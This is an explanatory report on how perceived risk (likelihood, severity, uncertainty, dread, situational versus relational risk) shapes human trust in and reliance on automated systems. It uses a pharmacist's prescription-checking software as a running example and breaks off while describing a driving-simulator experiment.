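# Perceived risk in human reliance on automated systems: its components, its measurement and its effect on trust

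## Trust, reliance and vulnerability

In the study of automation, perceived risk is a person's own judgement of the harm that could come from a task or from leaving it to a machine. It matters because people who work with automated systems repeatedly decide whether to act on a system's output, check it first or do the work themselves, and they sometimes rely on the system too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours, and paper mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Following Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation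 *misuse* and the rejection of its capabilities *disuse*.

People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, so trust is a common explanation for both reliance and rejection. Most accounts of trust involve the possibility of loss, but researchers have studied this possibility far less than trust itself. In a 2022 review of the foundational theories, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker found only limited research on trust in automation and risk together.

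A hospital pharmacist might use software that checks each prescription for errors, such as a dose too high for the patient's weight or two drugs that interact badly. The software shows an alert when it detects a problem and nothing when it doesn't. The pharmacist can act on the result at once, look up the dose first, or ignore the software and check the prescription herself. If she and the software both miss an error, the patient may come to harm and she may lose her licence. *Vulnerability* is this exposure to loss if the system fails.

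### Two definitions of trust

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, analysed the two papers that researchers on trust in AI cite most often for a definition. One is the review by Lee and See, which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system, so long as it acts on the world on someone's behalf. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist's goal is to let no harmful prescription leave the counter. She is uncertain because she cannot know beforehand whether the software has caught every error, and she is vulnerable because she and the patient would suffer the consequences if it missed one. Her trust is her attitude, more or less favourable, about how far the software will help her under these conditions.

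The other, older definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts. Mayer and colleagues had two people in mind, such as a supervisor who hands an important account to an employee, and they restricted the definition to trust in a party whom the person perceives as acting with volition. Software fits that restriction badly because, as Lee and See acknowledge, automation has no intentions of its own. They add, however, that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may ascribe motives to machines as these take on human characteristics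 such as speech.

Another difference between the definitions matters more for the study of risk. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, whereas the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is an intention. Lee and See borrow this distinction from Ajzen and Fishbein, in whose scheme beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude because workload, self-confidence and many other factors also affect what a person does, so a researcher who calls the intention or the behaviour "trust" risks confusing the effect of trust with the effects of those other factors.

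Wisniewski and colleagues regard the two definitions as compatible, since in both papers an attitude guides an intention. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention. In this report, by contrast, *trust* always means the attitude, and *reliance* means the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, without doing or checking the work oneself.

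### When trust and reliance come apart

A pharmacist usually relies on her software when dispensing medication because she trusts it, but trust and reliance can each occur without the other.

Suppose she trusts the software, but it takes two minutes to load a file and a patient is waiting with a simple prescription for an antibiotic, so she checks the dose from memory. Lee and See note that an operator may not have time to engage automation that she trusts and intends to use, and that the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. Great confidence in her own ability could also lead her to check the dose herself. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation was based on the participants' own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in their own ability.

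Suppose a pharmacist doubts her prescription-checking software because she has seen it approve a dose that was plainly too high. Her employer requires her to clear each prescription within a minute, so she has no time to check the doses herself. She relies on the software without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe the same situation between people as cooperation without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager will punish the colleague for any damage, or if he has no alternative.

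Data also show that trust and reliance can differ, so a researcher interested in both has to measure both. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) points to experiments in which people's ratings of their trust did not correspond with their actions. Lee and See cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated aids. Trust and reliance are still related, however. In another study that Lee and See summarise, an equation for how trust falls after a fault and recovers over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

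Reliance on software is a matter of degree, because a person can use the software but still do some *verification*, which means checking its output before acting on it. A pharmacist who opens the reference book for every prescription the software has passed relies on it very little, whatever she thinks of it, but she relies on it a good deal if she opens the book for only one prescription in twenty. Lee and See treat reliance as all-or-nothing for ease of discussion and admit that this is a simplification. Every check takes time, so infrequent checking is not always careless, and it may be the best choice when failures are rare enough.

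### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on an alert, as when a pharmacist sees one on the screen and stops to telephone the doctor. *Reliance*, in a narrow sense, is taking no precaution while the system is silent, as when the pharmacist sees no alert and hands over the medicine. Reliance in the general sense includes both responses, so a separate term for compliance is needed only when a study measures them separately.

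Compliance with alerts and reliance on their absence deserve separate treatment because the errors behind them have different consequences. A false alarm means a telephone call and some irritation for the pharmacist, whereas a miss may harm the patient, and nothing on the screen marks it. She may well heed every alert and still read through each prescription that raised none, in which case her compliance is high but her reliance is low.

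False alarms reduce compliance with warnings. Lee and See report that people tend to respond more slowly to warnings when false alarms occur, and that gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect by changing people's beliefs about the warnings. They also describe an earlier experiment by Meyer, in which people were more cautious with automation that signals an abnormal state than with automation that signals normal operation.

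### Whether trust presupposes risk

For Mayer and colleagues, to trust is to be willing to be vulnerable, and to be vulnerable is to have something important to lose. A person with nothing important to lose therefore has no occasion for trust. Mayer and colleagues trace this point to Deutsch (1958) and cite Kee and Knox for the further condition that the person must be aware of the risk. Stuck and Tomlinson take much the same view of trust in people and in automation, holding that it is necessary only where risk exists or where someone perceives it.

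People often take risks without trusting anyone. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who plants crops and takes a chance on the rain. He may lose a good deal, but he does not make himself vulnerable to another party. They also insist that the willingness to be vulnerable carries no risk in itself. The pharmacist can think well of the software without risk until she relies on it when dispensing. Trust therefore presupposes a potential loss that she would expose herself to if she acted.

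Mayer and colleagues hold that the *need* for trust arises only in a risky situation. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) goes further and makes risk a condition for trust in AI to exist at all. The paper defines risk as an undesirable event that might or might not result from the interaction, and it requires that the person perceive the event as both undesirable and possible. In its example, a loan officer uses an AI system's credit score, and the question of trust comes up only if a default would be bad for the officer and the officer understands that the score could be wrong.

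An officer who believed the score infallible would therefore not be trusting it, although in everyday speech this is the person who trusts it most. Luhmann, whom Mayer and colleagues quote, calls this state confidence. His example is someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon and never considers taking one.

The weaker claim is easier to defend. A pharmacist who has left the profession may still believe that the software is excellent, and it would be unreasonable to deny that she has an attitude towards it. But that attitude no longer has a role, because none of her goals depends on the software. Lee and See likewise hold that trust is not a consideration where a person does not depend on the other party for anything related to her goals.

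When people have nothing to lose, their reliance on an automated system is a poor guide to their trust in it. Suppose the pharmacist works through a hundred invented prescriptions in a training room, with no patients and no score, and can go home when she has finished. She suspects that the software is poor, but she accepts its result every time because checking takes time and a mistake has no consequences. An observer who counted her acceptances would put her reliance at 100% and might wrongly conclude that she trusts the software completely. She might also override software that she does trust, out of curiosity. Lee and See note that operators sometimes knowingly sacrifice performance to learn how a system behaves, and in the training room she can do so without risk. Miller therefore requires that, in any study of trust, misplaced trust or distrust have some downside and that participants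 know about it.

Outside the laboratory, people arguably rarely use automation with nothing at risk. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of people who use an everyday app to identify birds, concludes that "trust" is the right word for their attitude because they use the app with uncertain outcomes and possible negative consequences, although participants differed in how much they had at stake. If a bird app meets the requirement of risk, few tools in actual use will fail to, and the requirement mainly rules out artificial tasks like the one in the training room. For other tasks, asking whether there is any risk at all is less useful than asking how much a person stands to lose, how likely the loss is, and how much of this she knows.

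### Actual and perceived risk

Actual risk is the chance and size of a loss in a given situation. Perceived risk is a person's judgment of both, and it often differs from actual risk because people seldom know the true figures.

Perceived risk can differ from actual risk. A trainee who wrongly believes that the invented prescriptions belong to real patients has reason to ask whether she trusts the software, though nobody can be harmed. A pharmacist who does not know that the software's database lacks a new drug faces a real risk without perceiving it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people weigh their trust against perceived risk before they act, so errors in perceived risk affect behaviour. If the pharmacist thinks that an overdose of some drug causes a headache at worst, when it can stop the heart, she will skip a necessary check and rely on the software too much. She will rely on it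 too little if she sees grave danger even in vitamin tablets, because she will check everything twice and keep patients waiting longer.

In both situations she may know exactly how often the software errs. If so, she has made no mistake by Lee and See's standard of calibration, which compares a person's trust with what the automation can do. Wisniewski and colleagues object that such standards leave out perceived risk, which for them includes how a person expects things to go without the system. They imagine a driver who has allowed enough time for the usual commute when an outdated navigation system recommends a detour over local roads. Staying on the interstate would most likely get the driver to work slightly early, whereas the detour's outcome is uncertain. The driver judges the navigation system accurately but has too little confidence in finding the way unaided, expects worse from the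 interstate than is warranted, and takes the detour. More accurate information about the navigation system would not have prevented this, because the driver's mistake was about the usual route.

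## Likelihood, severity and uncertainty as parts of risk

A pharmacist who calls a prescription risky may mean that an error in it is probable, that an error would do great harm, or that she cannot tell what would happen. *Likelihood* is the probability of a bad outcome, and *severity*, also called the stakes, is the size of the loss if it occurs. *Uncertainty* is not knowing which outcome will occur or, in a stronger form, not knowing how probable each outcome is. Writers on risk agree that likelihood and severity matter, but disagree about how to combine them and about whether uncertainty is a separate part of risk or already contained in likelihood.

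### The engineering definition

Engineers usually define risk by likelihood and severity alone. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard for machine designers, better known as ISO 12100, defines risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Harm means physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A blade is a hazard even in an empty room, but the risk depends on how likely it is to cut someone and how bad the cut would be. The definition is not specific to machines, since Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, takes the same wording from a 1999 guide to safety standards in general. ISO is now revising the standard, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) says that public comment on the draft ends on 14 September 2026.

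The probability in this definition is the probability of harm, which is usually much lower than the probability that a system fails. Under ISO 12100, it depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 2% of prescriptions contain a dangerous error and the pharmacist's software misses 5% of those errors. One prescription in 1,000 is then both dangerous and unflagged. If the pharmacist, a nurse or the patient notices half of these in time, one prescription in 2,000 causes harm. A pharmacist who knows the software's miss rate exactly may still misjudge the likelihood of harm if she is wrong about how often doctors make dangerous errors or how often someone else catches them.

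An experiment that raises likelihood and severity together cannot show which of them changed people's behaviour. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, quote the ISO definition and compare a low-risk with a high-risk drive in a simulator. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, which the researchers added to suggest that an accident had become more likely. They also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. The weather and the swerves mainly affect likelihood and the payment gave drivers something real to lose, so any difference between the two drives is an effect of all these changes together.

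### Kinds of loss

ISO 12100 leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. That is reasonable in a standard meant to keep machines from injuring people, but people who rely on automation can lose much besides their health. *The Components of Perceived Risk* (Jacoby and Kaplan, 1972), a study of shoppers' judgements, distinguishes financial, physical, social and psychological risk, and the risk that a product does not work properly. Other consumer researchers added the loss of time.

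The main kinds of loss from automated systems are bodily, financial, social and temporal, and a single failure can cause all four. If the pharmacy software fails to flag an overdose, the patient may fall ill, the pharmacy may have to pay compensation, the pharmacist may lose the respect of her colleagues, and someone will spend days investigating. The patient bears the bodily loss, but the pharmacist decides whether to rely on the software, so her perceived risk depends partly on how much weight she gives to harm to the patient.

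Lost workdays, financial losses and injuries have no common unit, so regulators often grade severity on an ordered scale. The British product-safety regulator OPSS describes European guidelines that sort injuries into four categories, from those that need only first aid to lasting illness or death, based partly on whether the victim can recover. Assessors may change a category that does not fit. Such grading requires judgement, which the US National Academies hold is part of any understanding of risk. It also limits how the grades can be used in calculations, because a category-four injury is worse than a category-two injury but not necessarily twice as bad.

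### The product rule

ISO 12100 speaks of a combination and its definition does not prescribe multiplication. Where severity has a number, however, people commonly multiply it by the likelihood:

risk = *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability of the loss and *L* is its size. If several losses are possible, one multiplies each by its own probability and adds the results. The sum is the *expected loss*, the average loss per occasion over a very long run. A textbook chapter, *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety*, treats the formula as a way of measuring risk, which is a weaker claim than saying that risk *is* the product.

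Suppose a pharmacy considers two programs for ordering stock. Program A makes a mistake in 10% of orders, and each mistake costs $10. Program B makes a mistake in 0.1% of orders, and each costs $1,000. The expected loss is $1 per order with either program. For a chain that places a million orders a year, the choice hardly matters, since mistakes will cost it about a million dollars either way. But a small pharmacy that places 100 orders will lose about $100 with program A, while with program B it has about a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $1,000 or more, which it may not be able to afford.

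Economists often describe this difference by the *variance*, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. It is 9 for one order with program A and 999 for one order with program B. *Coping with Uncertainty*, a paper on how people make decisions in practice, lists a definition by Arrow in which risk increases with variance. Variance measures how spread out the outcomes are, but not whether they are good or bad. Andreassen points out in *The Psychology of Risk* that an investment certain to lose $5 then counts as less risky than one with a chance of gaining $10. Safety bodies sometimes use a similarly broad definition. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative, although ERA elsewhere defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm.

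People rarely treat prospects with the same expected loss as equivalent. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a hypothetical choice between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and taking a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Both options have an expected loss of 5 pounds, yet 83% chose the certain loss. When the researchers changed the losses to gains, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5. A dislike of variance would explain the first result but not the second, in which most people chose the option with the greater variance.

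### Expecting a loss and perceiving a risk

In *Reconceptualizing the Determinants of Risk Behavior*, the management scholars Sitkin and Pablo (1992) define the risk of a decision as the extent of uncertainty about whether it will lead to significant or disappointing outcomes. This definition is broader than the engineering one because an outcome can be disappointing without causing harm. For example, a pharmacy might buy software hoping to save an hour a day and save only ten minutes.

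They wanted to explain why studies of risk in organisations had produced contradictory results. They proposed that features of a situation affect behaviour largely through two characteristics of the decision-maker, perceived risk and *risk propensity*, a person's general readiness to take risks. Thompson (2015), in *Supply Chain Managers and Risk Behavior*, summarises the model as one in which individual factors work through risk propensity, while the organisation and the problem at hand work through perceived risk. Two pharmacists who agree about the risk of skipping a check may still act differently because their risk propensity differs. The model was theoretical, and more than twenty years later Thompson still considered it not fully tested.

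Yates and Stone (1992), in *The Risk Construct*, name three elements of risk: possible losses, the significance of those losses, and uncertainty about them. Separating a loss from its significance is useful because the same loss can matter much more to some people than to others. A $1,000 fine is a nuisance to a hospital but may be a month's rent to a trainee. Severity in their account depends partly on who stands to lose, so a risk assessor could not judge it from the situation alone.

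These definitions differ most from the engineering one when a loss is certain. Suppose the pharmacist knows that her software never recognises a certain new drug. If she relies on it for a prescription in which that drug would cause harm, harm is certain unless someone else steps in. Her risk is at its maximum under the product rule, because the probability is 1. Under the definitions of Sitkin and Pablo and of Yates and Stone, she faces a known loss but no risk, because nothing is uncertain. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of risk, as an undesirable event that might or might not occur, also implies that she faces no risk.

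Ordinary usage favours the uncertainty-based view, since nobody would say that a man who has already agreed to pay a fine *risks* paying it. A person who is certain that a system will fail therefore expects a bad outcome but does not perceive a risk. In practice, a pharmacist who is sure that the software will fail on the new drug simply checks all such prescriptions herself. If she thought that it failed on about half of them, she would have to decide each time whether to check.

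For most automation, though, the two views give much the same result. One measure of uncertainty about whether a failure will occur is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single yes-or-no event with probability *p*. It rises until the probability reaches 50% and then falls. When a failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, likelihood and uncertainty both increase, so risk increases under any definition discussed here. Uncertainty falls as likelihood rises only in systems that fail more than half the time, and people seldom use those for long.

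### Known and unknown failure rates

"Uncertainty" can mean knowing the odds but not the outcome, or knowing neither. Suppose thorough tests have shown that one program misses 5% of dangerous errors. The pharmacist does not know whether it will miss the next one, but she knows the odds. A newer program has had little testing, and she knows only that its miss rate is between 0 and 10%, so she does not know the odds either. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved "risk" for odds that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot. Later writers often call the lack of precise odds *ambiguity*, a definition that *Coping with Uncertainty* attributes to Hogarth.

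If the pharmacist regards every miss rate between 0 and 10% as equally likely, the chance that the newer program misses the next dangerous error is 5%, the same as for the tested one. The expected loss on that prescription is also the same, but the programs differ over many prescriptions. The table compares their results over 100 dangerous errors, assuming that misses are independent once the rate is fixed.

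| | Miss rate known to be 5% | Miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misses | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no misses | 0.6% | 10% |
| Chance of ten or more misses | 3% | 12% |

The newer program is more likely to turn out excellent and more likely to turn out poor. The pharmacist also learns more from using it. If it catches the first twenty dangerous errors, she can lower her estimate of its miss rate from 5% to about 3.4%, whereas twenty successes would not change her estimate for a program whose rate she already knows. To learn this, she has to check the prescriptions that the software passed, because it displays nothing when it misses an error. An unknown failure rate is therefore a reason to check the software's work, and the product rule omits this reason when it is applied to one prescription at a time.

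People also seem to dislike unknown odds in themselves. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one urn and wins $100 if it has that colour. Ellsberg reported that many people did not mind which colour they bet on but preferred to draw from the urn with the known proportion.

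No single set of probabilities can justify this pattern. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red acts as though the chance of red in the unknown urn were below one half. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she acts as though the chance of black there were below one half. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 1. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the quality of their information about the odds as well as to the odds themselves. Sitkin and Pablo allow for this by including a person's confidence in her own estimates in the perception of risk.

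Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, and his bets offered gains at roughly even odds, whereas a missed overdose is an improbable loss. Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed the later experiments in *Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015) and found that people often prefer unknown odds when a loss is fairly likely. When a loss is unlikely, they tend to prefer known odds, which suggests that a pharmacist would feel safer with the well-tested program. But the evidence comes from urns and other gambles in which people accept the stated odds. A pharmacist may doubt the manufacturer's figure of 5%, in which case she would not consider either program's failure rate known.

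### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Kahneman and Tversky explained their participants' choices by replacing both factors of the product. In place of the probability they put a *decision weight*, which is the influence that the probability has on the choice, and in place of the amount they put its subjective value. In a later version of the theory, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they estimated both from the choices of 25 graduate students among gambles for money. For losses, their formulas with the typical student's values are:

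*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Here *w* is the decision weight of a loss with probability *p*, and *v* is the subjective value of losing the amount *x*. The formula for *w* overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A 10% chance counts as about 17%, a 0.1% chance as about 0.84% (more than eight times its true size), and a 90% chance as only 77%. The exponent 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, so losing $1,000 feels less than a hundred times as bad as losing $10.

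Applied to the ordering programs, and to a fixed charge of $1 per order for comparison, the formulas give the following results.

| Prospect for one order | Expected loss | Variance | Subjective loss (*w* × *v*, without the minus sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of $1 | $1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 10% chance of losing $10 | $1 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $1,000 | $1 | 999 | 8.3 |

The rare, large loss is nearly three times as bad as the frequent, small one, entirely because people overweight its small probability. Diminishing sensitivity reduces the difference. The figure for the rare loss is rough because the gambles in the 1992 study did not include probabilities below 1%. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that people either overweight very improbable events or ignore them, and it is hard to predict which they will do.

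The factor 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the finding that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. For example, most people reject a coin toss that would win or lose them $100. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer, 2024) puts the average factor at about 2. Loss aversion is a common explanation for caution, but it cannot explain why people judge two losses differently, because it multiplies both by the same number. It matters when someone weighs a possible loss against a gain, as when the pharmacist weighs the harm of a missed overdose against the minutes she would save by not checking. Even then, its effect depends on what she is used to, because if she regards the quick procedure as normal, she may experience the minutes spent checking as a loss too.

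Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave the 1979 choices between gambles to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, although the effects were often smaller. Some models of automation use have the same structure as prospect theory. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one that values automatic and manual control by multiplying the utility of each payoff by a subjective probability weight. This similarity is not evidence that the weights estimated from gambles apply to automation.

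One reason to doubt that they do is that Kahneman and Tversky told people the probabilities, whereas users of automation mostly learn them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev let students learn the odds of hidden gambles by drawing outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. The students chose as though they gave rare events too little weight, partly because many had never drawn one. Similarly, a pharmacist whose software makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of orders has about a 90% chance of seeing none in her first 100 orders. She could easily come to think the danger negligible, while a colleague who has only read the 0.1% figure may exaggerate it. This too is an inference from gambles, but the students' conditions were closer to everyday work with automation than those of the original experiments.

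### Dread, unfamiliarity and feeling

Gambles for money differ only in their amounts and odds, but real hazards have other qualities that affect how risky people judge them to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants also judged, for example, whether people face each risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how new it is.

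Ratings of these qualities fell into two groups, which Slovic calls *dread risk* and *unknown risk* in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed, and high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier laypeople judged it to be. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth.

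In the same line of research, laypeople rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain this gap. But they also expected an enormous number of deaths in a disastrous year. If they thought such a year was likely enough, their expected loss over the long run was also high, and their ratings were closer to the product rule than they appear. The result clearly shows that deaths in an average year do not determine perceived risk, but it is weaker evidence that people disregard expected loss.

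Handing a task to a machine means giving up some control, often to something new whose errors are hard to see, so dread and unfamiliarity may well raise the perceived risk of automation. The original studies did not test this, because their participants compared entire technologies as members of the public and did not decide whether to act on a device's output. The correlations also describe average ratings across hazards and may not hold for one person's judgements across situations. In addition, much office software poses no risk of bodily harm. In *Perceptions of Computing Risks*, Garg and Camp ask whether findings about how people perceive physical dangers apply to information security, where such harm is absent.

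Dread is also a feeling, and people may judge risk by how they feel without estimating likelihood or severity. Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and Welch argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own estimates of it, and that when they do, the emotions tend to determine what people do. A vivid image of a disaster frightens people almost as much when the disaster is improbable as when it is likely. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson found in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that telling people a technology had great benefits often lowered their judgement of its risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. This could be because the information made them like the technology more, and they judged both its benefits and its risk by that liking.

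The kind of loss can affect how much likelihood matters. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss, either $20 in cash or a painful but harmless electric shock. Under the product rule, they should pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of the loss as to avoid a 1% chance. The median price rose from $1 to $18 for the cash, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Students would pay a good deal to avoid even a slight chance of pain, and only a little more when the pain was nearly certain.

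If people treat the failures of automation in the same way, better reliability will reduce perceived risk much more for some tasks than for others. A stock-ordering program whose errors cost only money should seem safer once its error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The same improvement in a program that checks doses might hardly reassure a pharmacist who pictures a dead child whenever she thinks of a mistake, even though the expected harm has fallen by four fifths. She would go on checking almost every prescription, which her employer would not expect from the error rate alone.

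## Risk in the situation and risk in relying on the system

A driver who calls a trip risky may be thinking of ice on the road or of steering software that lets the car drift out of its lane. *Situational risk* comes from the task and its surroundings, whichever system a person uses, while *relational risk* comes from relying on a particular system. A pharmacist dispensing a chemotherapy drug faces high situational risk because a wrong dose would be dangerous whatever software she used. She faces high relational risk if her software often misses errors.

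Situational risk and relational risk each involve both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Two programs that check prescriptions may miss the same number of errors, but one may miss only doses that are slightly too high while the other misses tenfold overdoses. Relying on the second program risks more severe harm, and this is a difference in relational risk because it comes from the programs. If the doctors at one clinic write unusually careless prescriptions, harm becomes more likely with any program, so the situational risk is higher there.

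### Three hard cases

One way to tell the two risks apart is to imagine changing only the system, and then only the situation. Suppose a car trip has one dangerous moment on an empty road and 20 in a storm. An excellent driving system mishandles one in 1,000 of these moments, and a poor one mishandles one in 50. Over 1,000 trips, the systems would mishandle the following numbers of dangerous moments.

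| | Empty road | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent system | 1 | 20 |
| Poor system | 20 | 400 |

The excellent system in a storm is as dangerous as the poor system on an empty road. To reduce the risk from 20 to 1, the driver in the storm can wait for better weather, and the driver on the empty road can get a better system. Both drivers might give the same answer to a questionnaire that asked only how risky their trip was, and a researcher could not tell from those answers which of them had doubts about the car.

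The number is 399 higher with the poor system in the storm than with the excellent system on the empty road. The storm alone would add 19, and so would the poor system alone. The other 361 arise only when the two occur together, because the number of dangerous moments is multiplied by the failure rate. The distinction between situational and relational risk therefore shows what could be changed to make a trip safer, but the danger cannot always be split between the two.

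A system that fails only in storms is the extreme case. If it handles every dangerous moment on the empty road but mishandles one in 50 in the storm, the numbers are 0 for the empty road and 400 for the storm. Either better weather or a better system would remove the whole risk, so a driver frightened in the storm could correctly blame the weather or the car's inability to cope with it.

An automated car can realistically become less reliable in rain and fog, because cameras work poorly in them. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a driving experiment in which the researchers deliberately made the car's stopping less reliable in low visibility and participants reported their trust after each intersection. In the condition with 80% reliability, the car failed at two intersections, in both good and poor visibility. In the condition with 60%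 reliability, it failed at four, all in poor visibility. If trust fell at one of those four, the cause could be the car's behaviour, the poor visibility or both. Comparing the two conditions does not show which, because they differ in the number of failures as well as in the visibility when the failures happened.

### The model of Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker built a model of trust that treats perceived situational risk, perceived relational risk and risk propensity as separate influences. They based it on the theories of trust they reviewed and on the few experiments that had studied some of the links.

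According to their review, both the presence of risk and a participant's perception of situational risk influence "behavioural trust", which this report calls reliance. For example, Perkins, Miller, Hashemi and Burns (2010), in *Designing for Human-Centered Systems*, found that people used an automated route planner less when there were more hazards on the roads. Situational risk can affect reliance without changing trust. A pharmacist may trust her software as much on the cancer ward as anywhere else and still check every dose there.

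The direction of this effect is hard to predict. A storm makes a failure of the automation more dangerous, which is a reason for the driver to take the wheel, but it also makes driving by hand more dangerous. A driver who can barely see the road may prefer to leave the task to a car with radar. The model is easier to test if researchers also ask people how well they think they would manage without the system, because the same storm could lead a confident driver to take over and a nervous one to rely on the automation.

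Stuck and colleagues report a strong negative relationship between perceived relational risk and trust, so people who see great risk in relying on a system tend to trust it little. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites a similar result for automated vehicles, in which initial trust correlated negatively with perceived risk and positively with perceived usefulness. These are correlations, so perceived risk could influence trust or trust could influence perceived risk. A pharmacist who sees her software approve a dangerous dose may perceive more risk and therefore trust it less. If a respected colleague praises the software, her trust may rise first and make the risk seem smaller.

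The model also includes risk propensity, a person's general readiness to take risks, which can lead people who judge a system alike to rely on it to different degrees. Risk propensity is easy to confuse with a readiness to trust machines. A cautious person may trust automation highly and use it because she considers her own judgement riskier. An adventurous person may ignore a navigation system because he enjoys finding the way himself.

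The evidence for risk propensity is thinner. The findings that Stuck and colleagues emphasise concern the two kinds of perceived risk, whereas risk propensity is in the model more because of theory, including the work of Sitkin and Pablo. It is also unclear how general the trait is, because measures of risk attitude based on choices in one area of life have predicted choices in other areas poorly. A man who gambles with his savings may drive very carefully, and a questionnaire about money might reveal little about how a pharmacist treats her software's output. A researcher who found no effect could therefore not tell whether risk propensity was unimportant or the questionnaire covered the wrong risks.

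In the model, trust leads to reliance, as Lee and See also hold. If the model is right, a change in the weather should mainly alter reliance, while a change in the system's reliability should mainly alter trust, which in turn affects reliance. An experiment can test this by varying the weather and the system's reliability separately.

### Unreliable warnings and fog

Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe such an experiment at the University of Michigan in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They distinguish *internal risk*, which arises from uncertainty about the automated driving system, from *external risk*, the uncertainty in the driving situation. These correspond roughly to relational and situational risk. They expected internal risk to reduce trust. They thought external risk would probably increase both trust and reliance, because people who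 feel vulnerable are more inclined to trust.

The participants were 36 licensed drivers with an average age of just under 23. Each sat in a simulator of a car that kept its lane and speed on a highway automatically. Ten times per drive, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead, either in the car's lane or in the other one. About eight seconds before the car reached it, a recorded voice announced the vehicle and told the driver either to take control or to do nothing. The car could brake in an emergency but not steer around an obstacle.

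Meanwhile the drivers searched for a letter Q among many Os on a touchscreen to their right. They earned one point for each Q they found and lost 25 points for a collision or for letting the car make an emergency stop. Everyone received $15, and the best performers in each condition won a cash bonus. Drivers had a reason to rely on the car, because they would find few letters if they watched the road constantly. But they would lose 25 points if they missed a real obstacle, so relying on the car also carried a risk, although only points and a possible bonus were at stake.

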